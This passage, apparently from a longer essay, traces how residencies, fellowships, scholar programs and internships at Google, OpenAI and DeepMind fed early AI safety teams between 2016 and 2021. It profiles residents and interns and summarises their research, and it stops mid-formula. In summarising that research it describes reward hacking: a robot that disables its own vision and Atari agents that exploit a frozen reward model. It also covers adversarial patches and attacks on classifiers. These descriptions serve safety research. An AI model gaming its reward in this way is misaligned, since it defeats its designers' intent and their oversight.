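# Residencies, Scholar Programs and Internships as Ways into Early AI Lab Safety Teams, 2016–2021

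## Early lab safety teams and the credentials they asked for

Between 2016 and 2021, Google, OpenAI and DeepMind ran paid programs for people new to machine-learning research. Google had a residency, OpenAI had a fellowship and a scholars program, and the labs also took interns. The labs had built most of these programs for other purposes, but someone who wanted to do AI safety work could try any of them as a way in. Safety work here means research or engineering whose stated aim is that AI systems do what people intend and do not cause serious harm.

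Early lab safety teams were very small and selective. Several of their members described the work and the hiring in interviews with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice.

### Three labs, two with safety teams

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in San Francisco as a nonprofit research lab. By July 2017 it had about 55 staff. Its safety team consisted of Dario Amodei, a physicist by training, and Paul Christiano, with a third person due to start within weeks, as Amodei told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. Sixteen months later the team had about six members and a couple more on the way, according to one of its engineers, Daniel Ziegler, who spoke to Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *PhD or programming?*

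DeepMind, a London lab owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, also had a technical safety team. Jan Leike joined when the team was so new that all three of DeepMind's founders interviewed him. In March 2018 he said in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) that the team was still small. That September, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018) announced a public blog for the lab's safety research. The blog's first post, by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, divided the field into specification (giving a system the right goal), robustness (keeping it reliable in unfamiliar conditions) and assurance (being able to monitor and correct it).

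By November 2018 DeepMind had two teams doing safety research: the Technical AGI Safety team and the Safe and Robust AI team, which worked on checking the behavior of neural networks. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the breadth of human ability. Catherine Olsson, an engineer at Google Brain, listed both teams in 80,000 Hours' guide for job-seekers, *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018).

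Google Brain, Google's own deep-learning research group, is harder to classify. Olsson wrote in the same guide that Google AI had no "AI Safety" team, though some of its researchers worked on robustness, security, interpretability (understanding what happens inside a neural network) and learning from human feedback. When Wiblin and Harris asked her what safety work Brain did, she said it depended on the definition, because few people there used the label but a fair number worked on making systems easier to inspect, correct and trust. Team names are therefore not enough to count the safety researchers among former Brain residents.

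### Problems a newcomer could experiment on

Brain had nonetheless been home to half of the six people who wrote the best-known safety agenda of the period. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wanted to get away from arguments about superintelligence and toward failures that researchers could study with the methods they already had. They defined accidents as unintended and harmful behavior that emerges from poor design, and picked five research problems "ready for experimentation today". An imaginary office-cleaning robot served as the running example:

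- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster, and nothing in its objective mentions vases.
- **Reward hacking.** Its designers reward it for an environment free of messes, so it disables its own vision and finds none.
- **Scalable oversight.** It should throw out candy wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask a person about every object.
- **Safe exploration.** It should try out ways of mopping, though not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
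- **Distributional shift.** Habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

The vase example shows what such experiments involve. A crude fix is to penalize the robot by the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the room's present state, *s*ᵢ, and its initial state, *s*₀. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that this robot would resist all change, including changes made by other people in the room. A better penalty compares the future the robot is bringing about with the future in which it had stayed passive, so that only its own effects count. But then someone has to define "passive", and suddenly stopping while carrying a heavy box is not passive. A researcher can test each of these ideas in a small simulated room and see how it fails, which takes competence in machine learning and a modest amount of computing but not a theory of superintelligence.

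OpenAI and DeepMind soon ran experiments in this spirit together. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, but for many tasks nobody can specify that reward well. The two teams therefore had a person watch pairs of short video clips and pick the better clip in each pair, trained a model to predict those choices, and used its predictions as the reward. Amodei told Wiblin that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip after about half an hour of human feedback. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that if the person stopped giving feedback while the robot kept learning, the robot drifted into behavior that the model had never seen, and the model gave that behavior confident but wrong scores.

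The daily work looked like ordinary research. Leike read papers, sat in meetings, decided what to try next and talked to the engineers building it. Ziegler told Wiblin and Harris that most safety projects at OpenAI in late 2018 had one researcher, "or maybe one researcher and a half". The exception was a group of about four trying to extend learning from human feedback to natural language.

### Scientists and engineers

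The labs hired for two kinds of technical role, and the difference mattered a good deal for who could get in. Research scientists choose questions and lead projects. Research engineers mainly write the code for new methods, make it run fast at scale, and find out why it does not work.

The line between research scientists and engineers was blurry on OpenAI's safety team. Ziegler guessed that about 75% of a machine-learning researcher's work was exactly what an engineer did, though the researcher was also expected to know the literature and come up with new directions. Leike described a clearer division at DeepMind, where engineers handled much of the implementation, which left scientists free to work on conceptual questions.

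Entry requirements differed much more than the work did. For engineers on safety teams, Olsson's guide for 80,000 Hours listed a bachelor's degree in a technical field or comparable experience, enough skill to pass a Google software-engineering interview, an interest in safety and, usually, a willingness to move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Some posts required no machine learning. She estimated that the others required at least 200 hours of focused practice in implementing and debugging algorithms. Ziegler got his job without a doctorate or any training program.

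### The standard credential, and Leike's advice

Labs asked more of scientists, usually a doctorate in machine learning or first-author papers at the field's main conferences, ICML, ICLR and NIPS (now NeurIPS). The first author of a machine-learning paper normally does most of the work, so a lab could use these papers to judge an applicant without relying on a degree.

Amodei told Wiblin that OpenAI did not lower its machine-learning bar for people who wanted to work on safety. In his experience, plenty of people were passionate about safety, but strong machine-learning talent was scarce. Chris Olah, his co-author on *Concrete Problems*, had never been to college, but Amodei thought that people without the usual education had to show more ability than people who had it.

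Leike's advice to Wiblin and Harris in 2018 is the most detailed public statement of what DeepMind's team was looking for. He recommended studying computer science and mathematics and taking the harder courses. He advised students to publish at least one paper before finishing a master's degree, because doctoral programs treat it as proof that an applicant can do research. He also advised them to choose a supervisor who has time for students over a famous one who does not, and to go to the main conferences having read the papers closely enough to ask their authors good questions. He thought that people tended to rush into safety research before they had the skills, and that those who became independent safety researchers early mostly did badly.

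This was a recruiter's advice to listeners who already cared about safety, not a hiring record, so it focused on what they lacked. It also applied to scientists rather than research engineers, who Leike said did not strictly need a doctorate. Even for scientists, he treated the degree as a stand-in for research skills, saying "a PhD is not actually the thing we care about". Still, Amodei had said much the same about OpenAI eight months earlier. Since the two were building rival safety teams and agreed on the bottleneck, they were probably right about it.

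Leike estimated that a doctorate took five or six years in the United States, or three or four in Europe on top of a master's degree. He told Wiblin and Harris that places had become extremely hard to get, partly because so many senior academics had left for industry. A program of six or twelve months that taught some of the same skills was an obvious alternative, and Leike and Amodei each named such a program. Leike said the Google Brain Residency gave people a similar kind of experience to a doctorate, and Amodei said a number of residents had gone on to apply to OpenAI or elsewhere. If Leike was right that research skill should come first, a program with no safety content could still be a sensible route into safety.

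### The four routes compared

Google's program was the most like graduate school. Google (2017) advertised it as a 12-month research training role, and in its answers to applicants Google compared it to a year in a master's or doctoral program. The opportunities site Mladiinfo listed the pay as a base salary with bonuses for joining and for finishing.

OpenAI divided newcomers more finely. The Fellows program was for people moving into AI research from another field, and *OpenAI Fellows Fall 2018* (Schiavo, Mordatch and Schulman, 2018) told anyone in the middle of a degree to apply for an internship instead. John Schulman was another co-author of *Concrete Problems*, yet the announcement listed multi-agent reinforcement learning, generative models and robotics as research topics, but not safety. OpenAI wanted interns who already had the standard credential or were close to it, asking for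 people in the final year of a degree with a strong body of scientific work, "especially first-author papers".

The Scholars program asked for the least research background. OpenAI (2018) offered stipends and mentoring to people from underrepresented groups who could program in Python and follow some calculus and linear algebra, and called it a myth that AI work requires a doctorate. The terms grew more generous in later calls, for the third class (OpenAI, 2019) and the fourth and last (OpenAI, 2020).

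In the table, a safety track means a stream reserved for safety work or a promised place on a safety team.

| Route | Intended entrants | Length | Pay | Safety track | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain Residency, later Google AI Residency | People with a technical degree or equivalent experience; Google encouraged non-traditional backgrounds | 12 months | Base salary, sign-on bonus, completion bonus | None; Google AI had no safety team in 2018 | Google, Google, Mladiinfo, 80,000 Hours |
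| OpenAI Fellows | People changing fields, with past projects or serious self-study | 6 months | Level of selective Bay Area software internships | None named | Schiavo and colleagues |
| OpenAI Scholars | Members of groups underrepresented in science and engineering; no doctorate needed | 3 months in 2018, 4 in 2020, 6 for the last class | $7,500 a month in 2018, $8,500 in 2020, $10,000 for the last class | None; the stated purpose was diversity in the field | OpenAI, OpenAI, OpenAI |
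| Internships (OpenAI's 2019 terms) | Students in the final year of a degree, with research and engineering experience | 3 months or more | No figure in the call | No separate track, but interns worked within a team, so safety work was possible | OpenAI |

Internships look better than the second-to-last column suggests. Amodei told Wiblin in 2017 that some OpenAI interns came from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's safety-minded group at Berkeley. Labs asked for the most credentials from intern applicants, and internships thus also had the most visible link to safety research, so it will be hard to tell what an internship added.

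### Getting a job, doing safety work, and staying in it

In May 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that all six Fellows from its fall 2018 class were joining the company full-time. Their hiring is not evidence that any of them did safety work.

Olsson's career illustrates the gap. She told Wiblin and Harris that at OpenAI she had worked on Universe, a platform for training AI systems on computer games, and then on a system for measuring how well OpenAI's agents played the game Dota 2. OpenAI had safety in its mission statement, but neither project was safety work in the sense used here. Her next job fits that sense better, although the lab had no safety team. She studied inputs that fool neural networks, and she said the aim was to get systems to learn the concepts that people hope they will learn. Classifying a job therefore requires a paper, a project or the person's own account of the aim,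 because the employer's name is not enough.

Staying in safety work is different again from staying at a lab. Leike left DeepMind, and a tally of DeepMind's staff would count him as a loss. But he became head of alignment at OpenAI in 2021, as 80,000 Hours noted when he returned to its podcast, and in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) he was co-leading a large new safety effort there. (He was by then recruiting machine-learning researchers who had hardly worked on alignment, so his view of what was scarce had not changed much.)

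A *lasting safety researcher* is someone who, according to public evidence, was doing or leading safety work five years after entering one of the routes. The five years are counted from entry, not from hiring, so a Fellow who began in September 2018 counts only if there is evidence from around September 2023. The last class of Scholars started in October 2020 and reached five years in October 2025. The work can be for any employer, including a university, a nonprofit or a competing lab.

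The five-year cutoff is arbitrary, and it excludes people who did four good years of safety research and then left. The reliance on public evidence is probably a bigger problem. Scientists publish papers, but engineers may appear on few of them, and some company work never becomes public. Any count of lasting safety researchers is therefore a minimum, since people with no recent public record may still be in the field.

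## The Google Brain Residency, later the Google AI Residency, from 2015

Google launched its residency in October 2015, about two months before OpenAI was founded. The first residents arrived in June 2016 for twelve months, according to *Google Brain Residency Program* (Dean and Phillips, 2017). Jeff Dean led Google Brain, and Leslie Phillips managed the program. They wanted to start people on careers in deep learning, or machine learning with many-layered neural networks. On the program's page, which did not mention safety, Google explained that many fields were taking up deep learning and needed researchers with hands-on experience of it.

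The first class had 27 members, all in Mountain View, California. The second started in July 2017 and had 35, according to *The Google Brain Residency Program* (Metz and Liu, 2017), which the two wrote at the end of their own year as residents.

### Who got in

Dean (2017), in *Submit your application by Friday, January 13th 2017*, told a mailing list for women in machine learning that residency applications had been open since September. Interviews would start in February, successful applicants would hear by April, and the residency would begin in early July. Applicants could have a bachelor's degree, a master's or a doctorate, but current students had to graduate first.

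Jasmine Collins, a member of the first class, told Google (2017) that she found the program the day before applications closed. Her adviser at the University of Pittsburgh had asked her to look into TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, and she came across the announcement in a set of Dean's slides. She turned her personal statement for graduate school into a cover letter and applied within the hour. She had one interview on coding and one on research. She thought she had explained her past research badly, but that her enthusiastic proposal for work she could do at Google had probably made up for it.

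Julius Adebayo, who joined a year later, told Google (2017) that he had the same two kinds of interview. He prepared by reading deep-learning papers, and some of his interviewers discussed them with him at length.

In *Writing a Google AI Residency Cover Letter* (2019), Katherine Lee and Ben Eysenbach, also from the second class, wrote that recruiters made a first cut from the cover letter, résumé and transcript, and researchers reviewed the remaining applications. Recruiters looked for a solid grounding in coding and mathematics and signs that applicants could cope with the uncertainty of research. They did not expect applicants to have proved a well-known theorem. Lee and Eysenbach also thought that what someone would add to the community mattered at least as much as technical skill, though they had been applicants, not selectors. They said there were many more qualified applicants than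 places.

Google published no breakdown of residents by degree, so nobody outside the company can say how many already had doctorates, but some certainly did. Colin Raffel, in the first class, already had the standard credential, having just finished a doctorate on machine learning applied to music. Google's page for applicants in 2018 profiled six current residents. Two had doctorates, one in epidemiology and the other in theoretical physics. Two others had come from master's degrees and one from a few years in industry. The sixth, Ishaan Gulrajani, had dropped out of college but had worked as a deep-learning researcher at the University of Montreal. Google presumably chose these six to show how varied the residents were, so they are a poor sample, but they suggest that "non-traditional" often meant an advanced degree in something else, or research experience without the degree.

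The requirements may also have risen. In his 2017 call, Dean asked for programming ability and the prerequisite courses. According to *all-about-ai-residency* (ankitshah009, 2018), a volunteer's list of such programs on GitHub, the requirements for the 2019 intake included experience with machine learning or its applications, and Google preferred people who had already done research in the field.

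### How the year worked

Google told applicants for 2018 that residents would spend two weeks in company orientation and introductory classes, then a week on a practice project. During those weeks they would also meet researchers and choose longer projects, either from a list or of their own devising. Google would assign mentors according to the project. A resident could have more than one mentor at a time, and the mentors would change as the projects did. A resident could therefore work on safety without a safety team if a researcher at Google was willing to supervise the project.

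Raffel's blog post about his year is the fullest account by a resident. He compared the program to a year of a doctorate without classes, which would be an early year for a newcomer and a later one for someone with experience. He read papers for an hour or two each morning and spent the rest of the day writing code for experiments. Several people acted as his advisers. The largest difference from graduate school was computing power. As a student he had spent a lot of time making code run faster on one graphics processor, but at Brain he could start experiments on dozens or even hundreds.

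His first project mostly failed. He wanted a model to discover the structure of a sequence, such as the words and sentences in a string of characters, by learning which items to keep and which to drop. On a standard speech-recognition test, it got about 30% of speech sounds wrong, compared with about 17% for the best systems. He still published the idea as a short workshop paper, and he reused the mechanism in a model that could produce output while its input was still arriving, which became a full paper at ICML. Another paper came out of a conversation with a fellow resident and a passing intern about a strange training method that works even though it sends error signals back through fixed random numbers.

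Ryan Dahl, a software engineer with little experience of machine learning, spent the same year on models that sharpen and colorize images. His difficulties were more basic than Raffel's. He found models hard to debug, and they took days to train, so each mistake set him back by days. Google's list of the program's publications includes two of his papers, so the residency evidently could take someone from ordinary engineering to published research in a year.

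After seven months, the class had submitted 21 papers, 14 of them to ICLR. After a year, Metz and Liu counted over 30 published papers, including 15 at ICLR and 11 at ICML, with another 18 under review. These totals seem to include workshop papers, which are usually easier to get accepted. Google's list labels six of its 14 ICLR 2017 entries as workshop papers. Even so, a newcomer could leave with published papers, which were half of what a scientist's job usually required. During the year, Collins published her first paper as first author, a comparison of neural-network designs that involved training thousands of networks over many weeks.

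### Safety by way of mentors

Little of this early work had anything to do with safety. None of the 43 titles on Google's list mentions safety, security or inputs designed to fool a model. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the safety paper *Concrete Problems*, was also a co-author on four of the listed papers, but they were about generating images and handwriting and about changing a model's behavior after training.

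The second class did more work relevant to safety. Google (2018) highlighted a reinforcement-learning algorithm that keeps a robot out of states it cannot recover from, a goal close to the safe-exploration problem in *Concrete Problems*. Another project was on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered or built to make a model err. It showed that images made to fool computer-vision models could also fool people who saw them only briefly.

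The third class produced a method for detecting inputs unlike anything in the training data. Meckley (2019), in *Highlights from the 3rd Cohort of the Google AI Residency Program*, used pictures of clothes to explain why this is difficult. A model that estimates how probable an image is can base its estimate mostly on the background pixels, so an unfamiliar object on a familiar background looks normal. The residents' method corrected for the background with a ratio of two probabilities. It addressed distributional shift, another problem from the same agenda, although the residents' new benchmark for it came from genomics.

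Some residents already had such interests when they joined. Adebayo told Google that he had come to deep learning as a skeptic and wanted guarantees that machine learning would be safe and reliable in the real world. He spent the residency testing methods meant to explain a neural network's decisions. Sara Hooker, one of the six residents on Google's 2018 page, had joined to work on the transparency, security and privacy of algorithms. The program gave Adebayo and Hooker supervision and computing power to pursue these interests.

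Raffel had been interested in music and sequences. After his year as a resident, he joined the group of Ian Goodfellow, a Brain researcher known for work on adversarial examples, where he expected to spend much of his time on machine-learning security. He also looked forward to mentoring residents and interns who wanted to work on the subject, so a later resident could learn about it from someone who had been a resident a year earlier.

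### Justin Gilmer's move from mathematics

Justin Gilmer, another member of the first class, came from a field further from machine learning. He finished a doctorate in mathematics at Rutgers University in 2015, working in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting. He decided against an academic career and began to teach himself to program, according to Quanta Magazine's *Google Researcher, Long Out of Math, Cracks Devilish Problem About Sets* (2023).

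His first papers at Brain suited a mathematician. With Samuel Schoenholz, another resident, he worked on a theory that predicts which settings allow a very deep network to learn at all, in the hope of replacing long searches by trial and error. He also co-wrote the paper about random error signals, one on a language model built to be easier to understand, and one on a method for applying neural networks to quantum chemistry. George Dahl, a Brain researcher, also worked on the chemistry paper.

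By the end of 2017 Gilmer was working on adversarial examples, and he co-wrote *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017). *Adversarial Patch* presented a printable image that makes a classifier output whatever label the attacker chooses. Earlier attacks mostly made subtle changes to one picture or object. The patch was conspicuous and worked in scenes the attacker had never seen, because it was so much more salient to the network than anything around it. An attacker could put the file on the internet for other people to print. Dandelion Mané had earlier written *Concrete Problems* with five others.

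The patch did not fit the way most researchers were then studying defenses, and seven months later Gilmer argued that their approach was mistaken. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, treated an attack as a game between an attacker and a defender, and asked what the rules would be in a real case. Does the attacker need one specific error, or will any error do? Can the attacker see inside the model, or only send it inputs and look at the answers? Who moves first, and do they play again? Most important for their argument was what the attacker is allowed to submit:

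| What the attacker may submit | A realistic case |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that nobody could detect | They found no compelling one |
| A given input, with any changes that preserve its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that would not look suspicious to a person | A disguise worn past a face-recognition camera and a guard |
| Anything that carries a required content | Spam with an advertisement in it, or malware that still runs |
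| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face |

Well over fifty papers on defenses used rules closest to those in the top row. The attacker receives a random image *x* with the correct label *y* and may add a change δ, as long as the size of δ stays under a small limit ε. The attacker then looks for the most damaging change:

δ\* = arg max *L*(*x* + δ, *y*), subject to ‖δ‖ < ε

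Here *L* is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is, and ‖δ‖ is a standard mathematical distance computed from the differences between pixels. Researchers scored a defense by the share of test images that the model still got wrong after the change δ\*.

Gilmer and colleagues objected to this partly because the distance does not match what people see. If an attacker shifts a picture sideways by one pixel, hardly anyone will notice, but nearly every pixel value changes, so the distance is large. Two images can also be the same distance from an original when one looks almost identical to it and the other is plainly damaged. A limit on ‖δ‖ therefore rules out many changes that are hard to see, and raising the limit allows changes that are obvious.

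They also doubted that real attackers would obey the rule. The usual example was a stop sign with tiny alterations that a self-driving car would misread. Someone who wants to cause a crash at an intersection can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which works every time and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Wind also blows stop signs over, so the car has to cope with missing signs even if its classifier resists small changes. A defense that resists subtle tampering but makes the classifier worse on ordinary signs may not be worth using.

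Defenses were also hard to score. Finding the worst possible δ exactly is computationally intractable in general, so researchers used approximate searches, and a weak search makes a defense look strong. Other researchers had already shown that 18 published defenses were less robust than first reported. Gilmer and colleagues described a warning sign they called hardness inversion, in which a paper reports that its defense holds up better against a more powerful attacker than against a weaker one. Since the stronger attacker could always copy the weaker one, such a result usually means that the search got stuck.

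Their criticism was limited to work that claimed to improve security. They accepted that there might be other good reasons to study small changes to inputs, such as understanding how models generalize to new data. Catherine Olsson's work at Brain on inputs that fool models had a reason other than security, so the stop-sign argument does not apply to it. A model that changes its answer because of an invisible alteration has learned something other than what its designers wanted, even if no criminal would exploit this.

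Gilmer's paper probably counts as safety work, because it was about stopping attackers from making deployed systems fail. But its argument is a reason not to count every robustness paper by a former resident, since a paper on small perturbations might be either safety work or an attempt to do well on a popular research problem.

Gilmer arrived without a background in machine learning and published on four quite different subjects in a year. George Dahl, his co-author on chemistry, shared equal credit with him for the 2018 paper, and Goodfellow was also an author. Nothing in Gilmer's public record suggests that he came to Google to work on safety or security. He seems to have found the subject through the people around him. The residency's loose design made this possible, though not likely for any particular resident.

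### First jobs

Metz and Liu wrote that many of the first class were staying at Brain as full-time employees and that others were starting doctorates at universities including Stanford, Berkeley, Oxford and Toronto. Two years later, Meckley reported similar outcomes and added nonprofits to the destinations. Neither post gives the numbers needed to calculate a conversion rate.

Some residents stayed at Google, and others went to graduate school. Raffel had planned to take a postdoctoral position at a university, but stayed as a research scientist because he knew of no other lab with as much freedom. Gilmer also stayed at Brain, and Lee stayed at Google AI. Eysenbach began a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. Collins, who had applied mostly as a backup for graduate school, went to Berkeley and credited the residency with strengthening her application. Melody Guan had intended to do a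 doctorate in statistics but enrolled in computer science at Stanford. Her case is better evidence than Collins's that the year changed someone's direction, since Collins was already headed for graduate school.

### A bigger program, and an unexplained end

By October 2017, when it was recruiting for the 2018 class, Google had renamed the program the Google AI Residency. Residents could now join the Machine Perception team or Google AI's New York group as well as Brain. The 2018 class was the first that Google spread across its offices around the world. By November 2019 the program had grown to nearly 100 residents at nine locations, according to Meckley. He did not make clear whether that was one class or everyone in the program at the time. The volunteer's list names nine locations for 2019, including Accra, Zürich and Tel Aviv.

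This growth probably did not help anyone looking for safety work. The robustness and security researchers were a small group at Brain, and Gilmer and Raffel had come across them by working in the same place. A resident on a language or health-care team in another city was less likely to meet them.

Google also let residents extend their twelve months to as many as eighteen, beginning with the next cycle. In the same post, Meckley invited applications for the fifth class, due to start in 2020. This is Google's last known general call for residency applicants. The volunteer's list gives a deadline of December 19, 2019 for that class and includes no Google residency for 2021, 2022 or 2023, though it includes other companies' residencies for those years.

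Google does not appear to have announced or explained the end of the program, and the reason is unknown. It probably took no new class after 2020, so the last residents could have stayed until about the end of 2021. These dates are uncertain because they rest on the absence of later calls and on a list that one volunteer maintained. Reuters' *Google drops engineering residency after protests over 'inequities'* (2021) reported that Google was closing its Engineering Residency after participants complained about unequal pay, but that was a separate program for entry-level software engineers from underrepresented backgrounds.

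## Safety internships at DeepMind and OpenAI, 2016–2021

Interns at OpenAI and DeepMind were usually still working on their degrees, whereas Google's residents had to finish theirs before they started. An intern joined a research team for a few months, worked on a project with staff researchers and tried to turn it into a paper. For someone interested in safety, an internship had a clear advantage over the residency, because an intern could join a lab safety team directly.

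### Who could apply

OpenAI opened applications for its summer 2019 internships in October 2018, on the same page as its Fellows program. Applicants had to be in the final year of a doctorate or an undergraduate degree, and free to take a job within a year of the internship. The second condition suggests that OpenAI used internships partly to try out people it might hire. Besides first-author papers, OpenAI wanted significant contributions to open-source machine-learning software and strong engineering skills. Interns could join a large project such as robotics, and also did their own research.

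OpenAI admitted undergraduates, but it was still looking for people who had already shown their ability publicly. Few undergraduates have written first-author papers, and those who had published them at the main conferences already held the standard credential. OpenAI did not insist on particular conferences, and good programmers could point to open-source work.

DeepMind's requirements varied by internship. *Ethics Research Intern* (2021) was open to doctoral students in fields such as moral philosophy, psychology and economics who had already contributed to published research. The technical safety internship, *Research Scientist Intern 2023 (Safety)*, required a doctorate in progress in any technical field, 16 to 20 free weeks and enthusiasm for making AI systems safer, but no publications. The general research internship, *Research Scientist Intern 2023 (London)*, was narrower, open only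 to doctoral students who focused on machine learning or a related field and had proven research ability.

Engineering internships had lower entry requirements. DeepMind's *Research Engineer Intern 2023, London* was open to anyone with two years of university study in a technical subject who could complete a project in Python. Applicants did not need machine learning experience, and DeepMind was especially interested in people it could later hire full-time.

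The three 2023 adverts come from just after the period, so they are only a rough guide to what DeepMind wanted in 2018 or 2019. They also list minimum requirements, which successful applicants probably exceeded by a good deal. Applicants for science internships already needed a place in a doctoral program, and Leike had told Wiblin and Harris that getting one required a published paper.

Richard Everett, who joined DeepMind through an internship, described the application process in an interview DeepMind published before its 2023 round. He first applied in 2016, during his doctorate, but did not get an offer. He applied again the next year and got an internship, then a full-time job. He had named the researchers he hoped to work with, and after a technical interview he discussed possible projects with them. To prepare, he reviewed first-year mathematics and computer science and read the team's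 recent work.

Everett worked on games and multi-agent systems, not safety. Interns on his team developed their projects with staff and typically had several collaborators and advisers, and the arrangements were probably similar elsewhere in the lab. Everett recalled that it was hard to choose one project out of so many in the time available.

Someone with no research record could first intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the Berkeley group from which some OpenAI interns came. According to CHAI's *Congradulations to our 2017/2018 Intern Cohorts* (2019), each intern spent a semester on a research project, mentored by a doctoral student from start to publication. One intern, Beth Barnes, then accepted a position at DeepMind, and another, Chris Cundy, began a doctorate at Stanford.

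Lab internships were therefore open to people without a doctorate, and at DeepMind probably to some without conference papers, but they were much less open to people outside a university. A self-taught programmer who was not enrolled in a degree did not meet the published requirements for any of these posts, though Ziegler's case shows that such a person might get an engineering job on a safety team without an internship.

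### Three confirmed interns

Neither lab seems to have published a list of its safety interns. But machine-learning papers often include a footnote if an author did the work as an intern, and some interns list the job on their own web pages. These sources confirm three safety interns, who did four internships between them, all at DeepMind.

David Krueger almost certainly worked on *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) as a DeepMind intern. According to a footnote, one of the paper's six authors did the work during an internship there, and only Krueger also listed an affiliation elsewhere, at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Siddharth Reddy of Berkeley worked on *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) as an intern, according to a similar footnote. The CV of Adam Gleave, also of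 Berkeley, lists two DeepMind internships. The first led to *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020).

| Intern | When | DeepMind co-authors | Subject | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Krueger | By 2018 | Jan Leike and four others | A research agenda for alignment | Leike and colleagues |
| Siddharth Reddy | By December 2019 | Jan Leike, Shane Legg | Learning what a user wants from imagined behavior | Reddy and colleagues |
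| Adam Gleave | May–October 2019 | Jan Leike, Shane Legg | Measuring how far apart two reward functions are | Gleave, Gleave and colleagues |
| Adam Gleave | January–May 2021 | Geoffrey Irving | Estimating the uncertainty of reward models for language | Gleave |

Leike worked with all three interns. By the end of 2019 he was leading DeepMind's agent alignment team, one of three teams in its technical AGI group, according to the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). We can therefore learn a lot from these internships about one supervisor, but not much about how the rest of DeepMind treated safety interns.

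The list is certainly incomplete. Some of OpenAI's interns from CHAI may well have done safety work, and an internship that did not lead to a paper could easily leave no public trace. Barnes is not in the table because CHAI did not say what kind of position DeepMind had offered. Because the evidence is mostly papers, it overrepresents interns whose projects succeeded, and nobody can calculate a conversion rate from it.

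Gleave's CV also shows how much an intern might have done before starting. He had come top of his year in computer science at Cambridge, as both an undergraduate and a master's student, and had worked at a hedge fund. By May 2019 he had spent almost two years as a doctoral student under Stuart Russell. He had co-written three workshop papers on inferring goals from behavior, helped design a Berkeley course on the safety and control of AGI, and advised Aaron Tucker, a CHAI intern.

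When Gleave interned at DeepMind, he did not yet have the standard credential, a first-author paper at a main machine-learning conference. His first came at ICLR in 2020. DeepMind was thus willing to take a safety intern without one, but Gleave was not new to safety and was already helping other people into the field.

### The agenda that Krueger worked on

Krueger's paper with Leike and others is a research plan with no new experiments. Reddy and Gleave both later worked on problems it describes. The paper starts from the "agent alignment problem", which is how to create agents that behave as their users intend. An agent here is a program that takes actions in some environment, such as a game or a robot's surroundings. Games come with a score, but in most useful tasks the goal exists only in the user's head.

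Their proposal, reward modeling, separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. It uses the same training loop that had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. The user gives feedback on the agent's attempts, a second program, the reward model, learns to predict the user's judgments, and the agent learns to get high scores from the reward model. The user keeps giving feedback as the agent improves, so that the reward model can learn to judge the agent's new behavior.

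Leike and colleagues asked whether this could work for much harder tasks, and they made two assumptions. The first is that a program can learn people's intentions accurately enough. They found this plausible because most humans can do it and machine learning can already handle fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between a cat and a dog. The second is that judging a result is often easier than producing it. If so, users can train agents to do tasks that the users can't do themselves.

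Leike and colleagues proposed using the method recursively for results that are too difficult for a person to judge. The user trains a first agent, *A*₁, on a task simple enough to judge without help. *A*₁ then helps the user judge a second agent, *A*₂, on a harder task, and in general *A*ₖ₋₁ helps train *A*ₖ. One example was an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take the user too long, so assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop. Each of these tasks is easier than writing the novel, and the user can train the assistants in the same way.

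This recursive scheme only works if mistakes do not build up. If *A*₁ overlooks something, the user will reward *A*₂ for the wrong behavior and may then rely on *A*₂ to help train *A*₃. The user also has to divide the judging among the assistants so that every aspect is covered, since an agent may handle any neglected aspect arbitrarily. Leike and colleagues suggested having one agent propose the division and another look for omissions. They left open whether errors would grow or shrink from one agent to the next.

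They also listed five obstacles to ordinary reward modeling. The user may not be able to give enough feedback, and the reward model may be wrong about situations unlike those in its training. The agent may exploit mistakes in the reward model, a form of reward hacking. It may do something unacceptable before anyone can correct it. Even with a good reward model, the agent may fail to learn the behavior that the model rewards.

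Reward hacking had already happened in earlier experiments with Atari games. Researchers had trained a reward model, stopped updating it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its real score in the game collapsed. Leike and colleagues said this kind of failure might be the greatest weakness of their approach.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" offers a set of research questions without guaranteeing success, and sets aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow. Krueger's contribution to the paper is impossible to separate from that of the five DeepMind staff members who wrote it with him.

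### Reddy's imagined behavior

Reddy's project addressed two of the five obstacles, reward hacking and unacceptable outcomes. An agent that learns from feedback on its own behavior has to do something dangerous before the user can tell it not to, so Reddy and colleagues had the user judge hypothetical behavior instead.

Their method, ReQueST, first trains a program on random behavior in the environment to predict what follows from each action. It then uses this predictor to generate hypothetical sequences of events, and the user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A group of neural networks learns from the labels to predict the user's judgments. The agent starts work only after this training, and uses the same predictor to plan its actions.

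The method stands or falls on choosing the right events to invent. For each question to the user, ReQueST looks for the sequence τ that maximizes

*J*(τ) + λ log *p*(τ)

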